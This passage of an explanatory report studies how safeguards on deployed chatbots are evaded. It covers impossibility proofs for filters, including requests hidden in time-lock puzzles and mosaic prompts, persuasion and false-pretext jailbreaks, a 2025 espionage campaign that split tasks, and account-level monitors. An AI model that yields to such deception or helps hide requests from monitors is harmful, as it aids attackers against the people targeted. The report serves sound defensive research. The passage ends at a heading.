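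The hypothetical developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found ones. Frequent updates hinder an attacker who is defeating the layers one at a time, because a bypass for one layer may stop working before the attacker finds a bypass for the next. Bans work well only if replacement accounts are hard to get. If opening an account takes only an email address, or an organised group can run hundreds at once, the five months in the example could shrink to days.

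### Choosing another layer

A new layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will add. Yang took each possible group of three judges and counted how many of the dangerous actions missed by all three would be caught by another layer. Across the four groups, a fourth judge caught a total of 22. A set of 174 fixed rules that match text patterns caught 86, although the rules' own miss rate was slightly higher than the fourth judges' average. Under the more lenient count, which credits a judge for passing a case to a human, the gap was smaller, with 31 caught by the rules and 21 by a fourth judge.

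Yang then added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the layer caught no additional cases that the three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but still caught nine cases.

The rules were useful because they work differently from a language model. The share of dangerous actions missed by both the rules and one Claude judge was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Using a judge from another company helped much less. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers on the strict count, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. Anthropic's combination of an activation probe with a separate classifier also relies on layers that work differently.

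However, adding a layer that uses a different method helps only if that method works on the attacks in question. The rule layer missed 53% of a set of cases that its rules did not cover, and an attacker who knows the rules can avoid all of them. The strong safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests let through 3% of one kind of automated attack but 19% of another, even though the second kind used about a thirtieth of the search effort. A developer who tested only the first kind would have badly overestimated the safeguard.

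The most useful further layer therefore catches attacks that get past the existing ones, does so against several kinds of attacker, and reveals little about why it blocked a request. A layer that can't do this may still be worth adding if it limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Any added layer must also avoid blocking legitimate users, because false positives accumulate across layers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on the first model, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of the seven layers when each ran alone, while the assembled system refused 83.

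## Mathematical limits on filtering requests and answers

A developer can reduce shared weaknesses and repeated tries with better engineering, but since 2023 several theorists have published proofs that a perfect filter could not exist. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker, and its relevance to a commercial chatbot depends on how well those assumptions fit.

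### A filter weaker than the model

A filter on requests normally has to use less computing power than the model it guards, since otherwise the developer could use the filter as the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap can make a request filter useless.

The setting is an untrusted model and a filter with only black-box access to it, meaning the filter's designers can send the model prompts and see its answers but cannot inspect its internal workings. The filter must run much faster than the model and let nearly all harmless prompts through. The harmless prompts must also be highly varied.

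The proof needs one assumption from cryptography, that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. Ball and colleagues use a version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, in which the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large secret primes, r is a random number smaller than n, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The solver starts with r and squares it t times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers do not help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them as a shortcut. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists for people who don't know the primes, but decades of experience suggest that none does. A large quantum computer would break this version. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but nobody knows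 yet whether the proof works with them.

Suppose a puzzle takes a billion squarings to open, and the model has time for all of them but the filter has time for only a million. If an attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle, the filter cannot distinguish it from random digits. A prompt full of random digits would look suspicious, but Ball and colleagues show that the locked request can be encoded in the many arbitrary word choices of ordinary writing. The filter then receives what looks like a harmless prompt, while the model recovers the puzzle, opens it and answers the request.

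Researchers have proved that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model for which an attacker can quickly produce harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

The weak point of the result is that it applies only to "some model". The researchers built one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds inside, and they admit that its behaviour is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a supposedly theoretical flaw that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the gap matters, reporting that other researchers have since exploited it in commercial chatbots.

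Quanta Magazine overstates the theorem by applying it to any safety system that uses less computing power than the model. If a puzzle takes t steps to solve, the theorem covers only filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that the paper does not calculate. If ε were one half, a puzzle that takes a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to well under a million steps. The theorem does not cover a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computing power.

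Ball and colleagues also prove versions for more powerful filters, but in these the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. This setup fits a sabotaged model better than ordinary misuse. They also prove a version for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, if the rewriting is mild enough for a hidden watermark to survive.

### Checking the answer instead

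A filter on answers has more information than a filter on requests, because it sees both the request and the response. Ball and colleagues point out that it is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. Their second theorem is about answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

They represent harm with an oracle, an imaginary judge that scores every answer but cannot be consulted by the model or the filter. Starting from any model whose answers are sufficiently varied, they construct a second model and an oracle that rates its answers as harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these answers from the original model's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof again relies on a locked message, this time hidden in the answer, which the oracle unlocks to judge the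 answer.

This theorem is weaker evidence about misuse than about answers with unforeseen consequences. In its main version, opening the lock takes so long that only an imaginary judge could do it. An adversarial user who needed to open it to read the forbidden help would therefore fail, as the filter would. The researchers note that an easier lock would also work, but a filter with enough time could then open it too.

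They conclude from these results that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety and that black-box access "will not suffice". This is justified as a claim about guarantees that hold for every possible model. It is most troubling for an outside company or regulator that has to police a model it cannot inspect. A developer who filters its own model knows how it trained the model and can inspect its internals.

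### Judging what a text means

Ball and colleagues' theorem on requests depends on the filter having too little time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) identifies a limit that would remain even with unlimited time. It covers filters that judge the meaning of a text instead of looking for particular words. Since language models read and write computer programs, such a filter would have to judge what a program does, which is undecidable in general.

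A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every possible input, however long it runs. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop. A program that has run for a year might finish tomorrow or run forever, and no method can always tell which.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. Therefore, no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless.

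A filter can avoid one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows this for guardrails that check an AI agent's programs before they run. No such guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one, but it can do the first by blocking everything or the second by blocking nothing. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist can cover every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many.

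Rice's theorem does not determine how many errors a filter must make. Antivirus software is useful even though it faces the same problem. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, since it assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length.

They therefore prove another result for answers of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answer into any code the user specifies. They also require the filter to treat a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it. But the filter receives only the answer, with no information about which codes the user knows.

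For any harmless answer, such as a weather report, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. Since the user might know the code, a filter that must block the text in any form the user could decode has to block the weather report too. The same argument applies to every other answer, so a filter must permit everything or nothing.

This is hard to use as an attack because someone who wants a forbidden text usually doesn't have it yet, and so cannot design a code that turns it into a weather report. A practical attacker would need a code that works on any text. The theorem also does not cover filters that see the request along with the answer, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, although undecidability still applies to them.

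### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

Even if a filter classified every answer correctly, a user could assemble forbidden content from permitted pieces by asking for each piece in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect how the pieces fit together.

In the extreme case, a system with only two permitted answers could still leak any text, one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character text would take 16,000 conversations. The filter might not block any of them, but anyone reviewing the account's logs would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

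Mosaics with fewer, larger pieces are more practical, but the user must know which pieces to request and how to assemble them, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that many users will not. If the pieces are single letters, the user must already know the whole text and gains nothing. Larger pieces help the user more, but a filter is also more likely to recognise one of them as harmful. The method therefore suits an attacker who understands the task and lacks only some of the parts.

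### Behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training does not depend on a separate filter, but it has a theoretical limit of its own. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

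P is the probability that the model assigns to each possible text before it receives a prompt. P₋ and P₊ are the corresponding probabilities for an ill-behaved source and a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source. Refusal training is supposed to make α very small.

Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1, the worst, and +1, the best. The ill-behaved source must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. If α is greater than zero, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

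(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The logarithms are natural. The number ε sets how close the model must come to the ill-behaved source's level, and β measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart. On average, each new sentence from the ill-behaved source multiplies the odds that this source wrote the text by more than e^β.

The proof resembles guessing which of two authors wrote an unsigned letter. Each sentence typical of one author makes that author more likely. A language model continues a text in the way that best fits what came before, so after enough sentences typical of the ill-behaved source, it continues as that source would.

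If α is one in a billion, ε is 0.1 and β is 5, the formula gives about 4.9, so five sentences are enough. If further training reduces α to one in a trillion, the required length rises by only about 1.4 sentences. These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Meta's Llama models.

Other precautions help only modestly under the same theory. A developer can put protective instructions at the start of every conversation, but the attacker can overcome them by lengthening the prompt roughly in proportion. If the system generates 1,000 answers and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about 1.4 more sentences at β = 5. In a conversation, the attacker also has to supply more text in total to overcome the model's own refusals.

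In an experiment on Llama 2, the researchers' estimates implied that about three sentences would make the model behave badly, and the observed length was similar. But the researchers could not extract an ill-behaved source from the model, so they trained a separate version as a stand-in. They tested agreeableness and anti-immigration views, neither of which resembles help with a weapon, because such help requires expert knowledge as well as willingness.

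Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller for a model without refusal training. They therefore conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

The assumption most open to doubt is that the ill-behaved source stays bad, and distinct from the other source, however long the prompt becomes. Any model's probabilities can be divided into two parts, but for a given behaviour there may be no division with these properties. The theorem also does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, because α would then be zero.

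### Later and broader claims

Newer work makes more sweeping claims, with mixed success. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

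The proof establishes less than that. It shows that a statement about the length of the shortest program that could produce a given prompt is unprovable, but a filter can block the prompt without determining this length. A filter that blocked every prompt would also be finite and perfectly robust, so a theorem of this kind has to include a requirement that the system remain useful. Vassilev's theorem lacks this requirement.

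*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a defence that rewrites prompts before the model receives them but leaves safe prompts unchanged. The defence must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change to a prompt never causes a sudden jump in the rewritten version. Since the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged right up to the threshold of harm and cannot jump there, at least one prompt exactly at the threshold must also pass unchanged.

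The paper extends this result to conversations and to several defences in sequence, so adding more layers of the same kind does not avoid it. But a prompt at the threshold is only borderline, and proving that clearly harmful prompts remain harmful after rewriting requires further conditions. The threshold argument does not apply to a classifier that blocks everything above a set score, because its output changes abruptly at that score.

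### From possible attacks to practical ones

These are all worst-case results. They show that some attack exists, or that some case will go wrong, but not how hard it is to find or how often it would succeed. A system can be breakable in principle and still be secure in practice, as encryption is.

None of the three main results amounts to a practical attack. Ball and colleagues' attacker can produce harmful prompts quickly, but only for a specially built model. The codes in Glukhov and colleagues' proof exist for every answer, but an attacker may need the forbidden text to find the right one. Wolf and colleagues' prompts are short, but the proof takes them from the ill-behaved source, which users cannot access directly. The proof also does not establish whether the resulting answers are correct.

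Vassilev's practical conclusion does not depend on the disputed proof. The proof contains no method for constructing attacks, so defenders can still look for weaknesses before attackers find them, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In NIST's announcement, he describes the goal as a state in which finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

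The theorems bear more directly on what a developer can claim. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), which is mainly about containing AI agents, argues that "safe" is a claim about every possible case, so no finite list of passed tests can establish it in general. Even a limit on prompt length would not make exhaustive testing feasible, because a model that recognises 100,000 different tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

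### What it costs to avoid the theorems

A developer could close the gap in computing power by using a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues' main theorem would then no longer apply. But running two large models on every request could roughly double the computation required, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy. If the developer used a copy of the main model, the copy would probably share its weaknesses. Undecidability and mosaic prompts would still limit a more capable filter.

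Detectors that read the model's internals, such as activation probes, require less computation and are a more promising way around these limits. Ball and colleagues' conclusion applies to filters outside the model, and Glukhov and colleagues explicitly exclude internal detectors from their analysis. Wolf and colleagues recommend research into methods that control a model's internal signals while it answers, but warn that the effect on the model's usefulness is unknown.

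But whoever runs the detector needs access to the model's internals, which an outside company or regulator may not have. Escaping an impossibility theorem also does not prove that the detector is secure. A probe learns from examples, and Glukhov and colleagues expect it would be hard to guarantee that such a method detects forbidden behaviour reliably.

Limiting what users can send is easier to analyse but reduces the model's usefulness more. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a cap on prompt length could protect a model in theory. With the values in the earlier example, however, the cap would have to be below five sentences, which is too short for a contract or a long piece of code.

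Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter approach, in which the system accepts and returns only texts built from approved templates. This might suit an email assistant that only schedules meetings and searches for messages. The developer could check every template in advance, and requests would have less room for hidden messages, since Ball and colleagues' proof depends on harmless prompts being varied. If all the requests and answers were fixed, a lookup table could replace the model entirely. Such a system would be far less useful than a chatbot, and checking every combination of answers for mosaics could still take too much computation.

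The remaining option is to accept that some attacks will get through and try to make the answers useless to the attacker. A developer could try to train a model without dangerous knowledge, but Quanta notes that this is difficult when models learn from nearly the whole internet. The developer could also make answers less informative. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) examines attackers who infer forbidden knowledge from permitted answers. To stop them, a defence must limit how much forbidden information the answers reveal, and the paper proves that any such limit makes the model less useful. For example, restricting what an attacker could infer from answers about viruses would also restrict what a vaccine researcher could learn from them.

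## Why social engineering is hard to detect

Even a filter that classified every text correctly would have no information about the sender beyond what the sender chose to write. Adversarial users can exploit this through social engineering, which means getting help by deceiving the model about who they are or what the help is for. A social engineer can make a request openly and lie about the circumstances, so that the model gives help that would be proper if the story were true. This differs from many jailbreaks, which disguise a forbidden request.

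### The same words from different people

Suppose 1,001 people send a model identical requests to find the flaws in a piece of code. A thousand of them maintain the code and want to repair it, and one is an attacker who wants to break into the computers that run it. Before reading the request, a developer who knew these numbers would put the chance that a given sender is the attacker at 1 in 1,001.

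Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the odds after reading it:

odds after = odds before × P(text | attacker) / P(text | maintainer)

Suppose one attacker and 1,000 maintainers all send a developer the same text. An attacker and a maintainer are equally likely to send it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that a given sender is the attacker stay at 1 to 1,000. A more skilled reader would do no better, because the texts are identical. The developer can help all 1,001 people or refuse them all, but cannot use the text to identify the attacker.

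Differences in wording sometimes help to distinguish attackers from maintainers. If a phrase were ten times as common among attackers as among maintainers, its presence would raise the chance that a request came from an attacker from about 0.1% to about 1%. But attackers choose their words and can copy a maintainer's. They can also claim to be maintainers as easily as real maintainers can.

Evidence from outside the text can change the odds if it is harder for an attacker to produce than for an honest user. Suppose the developer asks all senders to prove that they control the code. 95% of the maintainers can do so, and the attacker has a 1% chance of doing so with a stolen password. The chance that someone who passes is the attacker falls to about 1 in 95,000. For someone who fails, it rises to about 2%, because about 50 honest maintainers would also fail. Proof of identity, or written permission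 from the code's owner, can shift the odds in the same way.

Such evidence can also mislead, because a genuine maintainer may turn malicious and criminals can steal proof of identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company disrupted, describes a criminal who tricked people into completing real identity checks for other online services and then took over their verified sessions.

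Some requests reveal their purpose, and developers withhold a few kinds of help no matter who asks. Intent matters most for dual-use requests, some of which look entirely innocent. In January 2025, a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) recounts that he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, a question any tourist might ask.

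### Kinds of deception

The most direct lie is a false role or credential, such as a user claiming to be a doctor, a teacher or a security tester. A model that has only the conversation can't check the claim. Real professionals mention their jobs too, often because it gets them a better answer, so a model that distrusted all such claims would serve them badly. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, a user who posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector had Claude draft documents for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic believes the user was connected with a Chinese defence manufacturer.

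Other users claim that an expert or an official has approved the request, or they appeal to sympathy to make a refusal seem cruel. People in real trouble write in much the same way, so a model trained to treat distress as a warning sign would fail them when they most needed help.

Gradual escalation begins with requests the model should grant and moves in small steps towards one it should refuse. Students also move from general questions to specific ones, so a rule against increasingly specific questions would block ordinary learning.

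A user can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, like the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described. The user can do this without lying, just by leaving out what the parts are for. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

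### Experiments on persuasion

Models also respond to social pressure that has no bearing on whether a request is legitimate. The largest test of this so far is *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. All three models were set to reason before answering.

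The study tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote it. For each principle, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two types of prompt, for a total of 126,000. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

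Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion.

| Principle | What it appeals to | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier step | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Goodwill towards people who give praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The duty to return a favour | 24% | 31% |
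| Scarcity | Fear of missing a limited chance | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | Shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The researchers warn against ranking the principles, because the size of the effect depended heavily on how they wrote each prompt. The large figure for commitment is especially hard to interpret, because the model in that test had already answered an easier chemistry question and may have been continuing the pattern of the conversation. Gradual escalation worked in either case, which matters more to a defender than the cause.

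The percentages are not typical refusal rates, because the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. The effect of persuasion can't be measured if the answer never varies. The models were also the smaller, cheaper ones in their companies' ranges. Results might be quite different for requests about weapons, which developers guard against more heavily.

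The work grew out of a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). In 28,000 conversations with an older model, GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The increase in the later study was less than half as large, which suggests that reasoning models are harder to persuade. But the earlier study also included an easier request, to insult the user, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

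Meincke and colleagues don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they think the most likely explanation is that models learn from human writing in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative answers. Better training could in principle correct this weakness. Praise for the model has no bearing on whether a request is safe, so a model can ignore it without losing useful information. A model can't dismiss a user's claim to maintain a piece of code in the same way, because the claim would be a good reason to help if it were true.

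### The espionage campaign of 2025

A campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November relied on a false claim of that kind. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

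The operators pretended to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. Security firms do red-team their clients' systems, so a well-meaning user could plausibly want this help. The group's software also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

The group's story got past Claude's refusal training, and the individual tasks contained little for checks to detect. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity was sustained. By then the group had already launched its attacks, so detection limited the damage but did not prevent it. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

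One obstacle the group faced was Claude's unreliability rather than a safeguard. The model sometimes overstated or invented findings, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Defenders can't count on this, since more reliable models would make fewer such mistakes.

### From one message to one account

A pattern of activity exposed the campaign, and a company can find such patterns only by looking beyond single requests. Checking one message at a time works poorly when a user splits a task across several messages, although it lets the system act before the user receives anything and doesn't require the company to keep a history.

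In 2025, Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard, Meta's filter, detects jailbreaks and the pieces of split tasks. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. Further training on the same kinds of attack raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

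A monitor that reads the whole conversation can detect escalation and contradictions in a user's story. This reduces privacy only slightly, because the model already needs the earlier messages to reply. However, a pattern takes several messages to form, and by then the model has answered the first of them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that, in tests, an ordinary monitor found nearly all cyberattacks that stayed within one conversation, while wrongly flagging about 5% of harmless sessions. But if a user starts a new conversation, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't see the earlier evidence.

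If the company links conversations to an account, it can combine weak signs of misuse from different days. The simplest method is to reread a user's latest messages, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of view by sending many harmless ones. The 2025 study by Brown and colleagues therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With a large model, Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single messages to 0.86 when judging users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large amounts of harmless traffic still caused many more false positives. The researchers also assembled their "users" from sets of generated questions instead of observing real people.

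Account histories do help companies find real attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. Nobody can tell from that number how many others escaped notice.

An account's history also may not match one person's activity. Anthropic's 2026 report describes freelancers in Russia who built software for a military drone swarm. The company linked nine accounts to them, eight of which had done only ordinary work. Stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the owner's expense, cause the opposite problem by putting an attacker's requests in an innocent customer's history. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

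Detection at this level intrudes much more on users' privacy, because the company has to store their histories to search them, and people ask chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles. It also takes longer, since a new account has no history to search.

### Across accounts and companies

An attacker who divides a task among several accounts leaves only a fragment of it in each account's history. Brown and colleagues built such an attack in 2026 to test defences, and an ordinary monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. They then designed a monitor that compares accounts while people are using the service.

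The monitor scores each request for suspicion, converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from other users. When one request scores high enough, or a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews the related conversations together to determine whether they belong to a single campaign. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

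The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It caught 65.8% of campaigns while interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate. To catch 85%, the new monitor had to interrupt 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one 9%. The new monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier, though an attacker could still get some answers before being caught.

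The advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and on a real service attackers are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps but does not solve the problem. Six red-teamers who knew exactly how the monitor worked attacked it for two months. Unexpectedly, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variations of the same method under different user names.

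Comparing accounts can cast suspicion on honest people because of what strangers wrote. If several security students work on the same exercise, their requests may look like parts of one campaign. A company also has to search everyone's conversations to find the few that belong together.

*TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor that links requests by their apparent purpose, without using account information. Two of its creators, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, later helped to show the limits of such methods in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts by comparing two cases in which three accounts each ask for one part of a task. In the first, a single attacker owns all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet. If the requests, times and account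 details are the same, the company's records are identical, and no analysis of them can distinguish the cases.

Sun and colleagues then work out the best possible defence. If honest users keep returning through recognisable accounts while attackers always open new ones, a new account is a useful clue. If honest requests for the same parts also come from new accounts, the clue disappears. The way to stop half of the attacks while blocking the fewest harmless requests is then to block, on average, half of all requests for one of the parts, harmless ones included. These results apply to an attacker who tries each part once. If the attacker can retry, their chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows, for any fixed low limit on blocked harmless requests.

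The researchers tested ten defences on 91 artificial tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within these limits.

Brown and colleagues report better results than Sun and colleagues, but the two studies make different assumptions. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor works when the pieces of an attack resemble one another and stand out from ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues assume that honest users ask for the same pieces, and that attackers can open accounts that the company cannot link to one another. Real services fall between these two cases. A company can make attacks easier to detect by making new accounts costly or by asking for reliable identification, but this would also exclude some honest people and reduce everyone's privacy.

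Even a company that could link all of its own accounts would have no record of what users do elsewhere. Anthropic notes in its report on the 2025 espionage campaign that it could observe only the use of Claude. An attacker who splits a task across several companies' models may look harmless to each company.

Companies can piece these fragments together by sharing what they find. By its own account, Anthropic has passed on its findings about weapons developers to the companies whose platforms they also used. But this sharing came after an investigation, when attackers may already have what they need. For instance, by the time Anthropic banned the accounts of a group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Sharing also means telling a competitor about a customer, and a mistaken report could cut an innocent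 person off from several services at once.

AI companies can't see how people use models on their own computers, because no company receives the requests. A consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Banning the consultant's account stopped further help with the design, but the platform kept working.

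### Will more capable models see through deception?

Careless deceivers will probably have a harder time as models improve, because better models should detect when a supposed nurse lacks a nurse's knowledge or when the details of a story don't fit together. Some of the evidence supports this. The reasoning models in the 2026 persuasion experiments sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. In the 2025 account-history test, the larger model gained much more from context than the smaller one did.

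Better reading of requests helps only if the text contains a clue. In the analysis by Sun and colleagues, even the best possible defence, which perfectly identifies what help each request would provide, can't determine who will combine the answers. Their proof also covers any signal that the service computes from the requests, including the activations that a probe reads, because further processing can't add information that the text lacks.

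Attackers can use more capable models too, for instance to keep a cover story consistent or to imitate a maintainer's writing style. A model could become more suspicious in response, but if an attacker sends the same request as a thousand legitimate maintainers, the model would be equally suspicious of them all.

A capable model would be more useful if it could look for evidence outside the conversation. It might check whether the account can edit the code, or whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. In the 2025 campaign, one call to a target would probably have exposed the pretext, since none of the targets had hired the supposed testers. Making such a call takes very little intelligence. But honest security testers often promise their clients confidentiality, and many would not want an AI company to contact those clients about their work.

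## How hard deployed models are to break, as measured

Testers can measure a model's protection by attacking it and recording how much work or money a successful attack takes. They usually look for universal jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts the hours its experts need to find one, and FAR.AI estimates what an automated search would cost in dollars. Neither measure has a threshold at which a model becomes secure.

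### Hours of expert work

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute counts a jailbreak only if it reliably extracts forbidden information that is almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

The institute compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests were about biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost anything else. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

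Two models are too few to show a trend, though, and these two may have come from different companies. The time also varies a lot among models of the same age. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) said that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others took five hours. The time can vary even more within one model. In one case, a jailbreak for biological requests took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes.

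This helps explain why public accounts of jailbreaking seem to contradict each other. A developer may truthfully report that a new model resists attacks very well on the same day that someone posts a toxic answer from it on social media. The developer is probably describing the few subjects that its strongest safeguards cover, while the post is about something else. Other public claims are hard to check. For example, a July 2026 claim that a single jailbreak worked on all models should be treated as unverified.

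Davies calls hours of effort a "pretty rough metric". The number of hours depends on how skilled the testers are and what they already know about the defence. Davies also says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. Seven hours of the team's work in 2025 therefore represents more skill than seven hours would have two years earlier, so the rise in hours probably understates how much the best defences improved.

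### Investment matters more than capability

More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the difference was tiny compared with the fortyfold gap between the two models in the timed tests. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan, an AI security company. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

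Davies admits that GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and resisting the competition's attacks differs from resisting a universal jailbreak in a heavily guarded subject. But the timed tests suggest the same conclusion. When the same model takes five hours to break on one subject and 10 minutes on another, its capability can't explain the difference.

The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences, and to which products they choose to protect. It adds that greater model capability can help an attacker. If the main model understands a language or code that a weaker monitor does not, the attacker can use it to get a request past the monitor. This is a practical example of the gap between model and filter that Ball and colleagues studied. A company that releases a more capable model without upgrading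 its monitor may therefore make its product easier to attack.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

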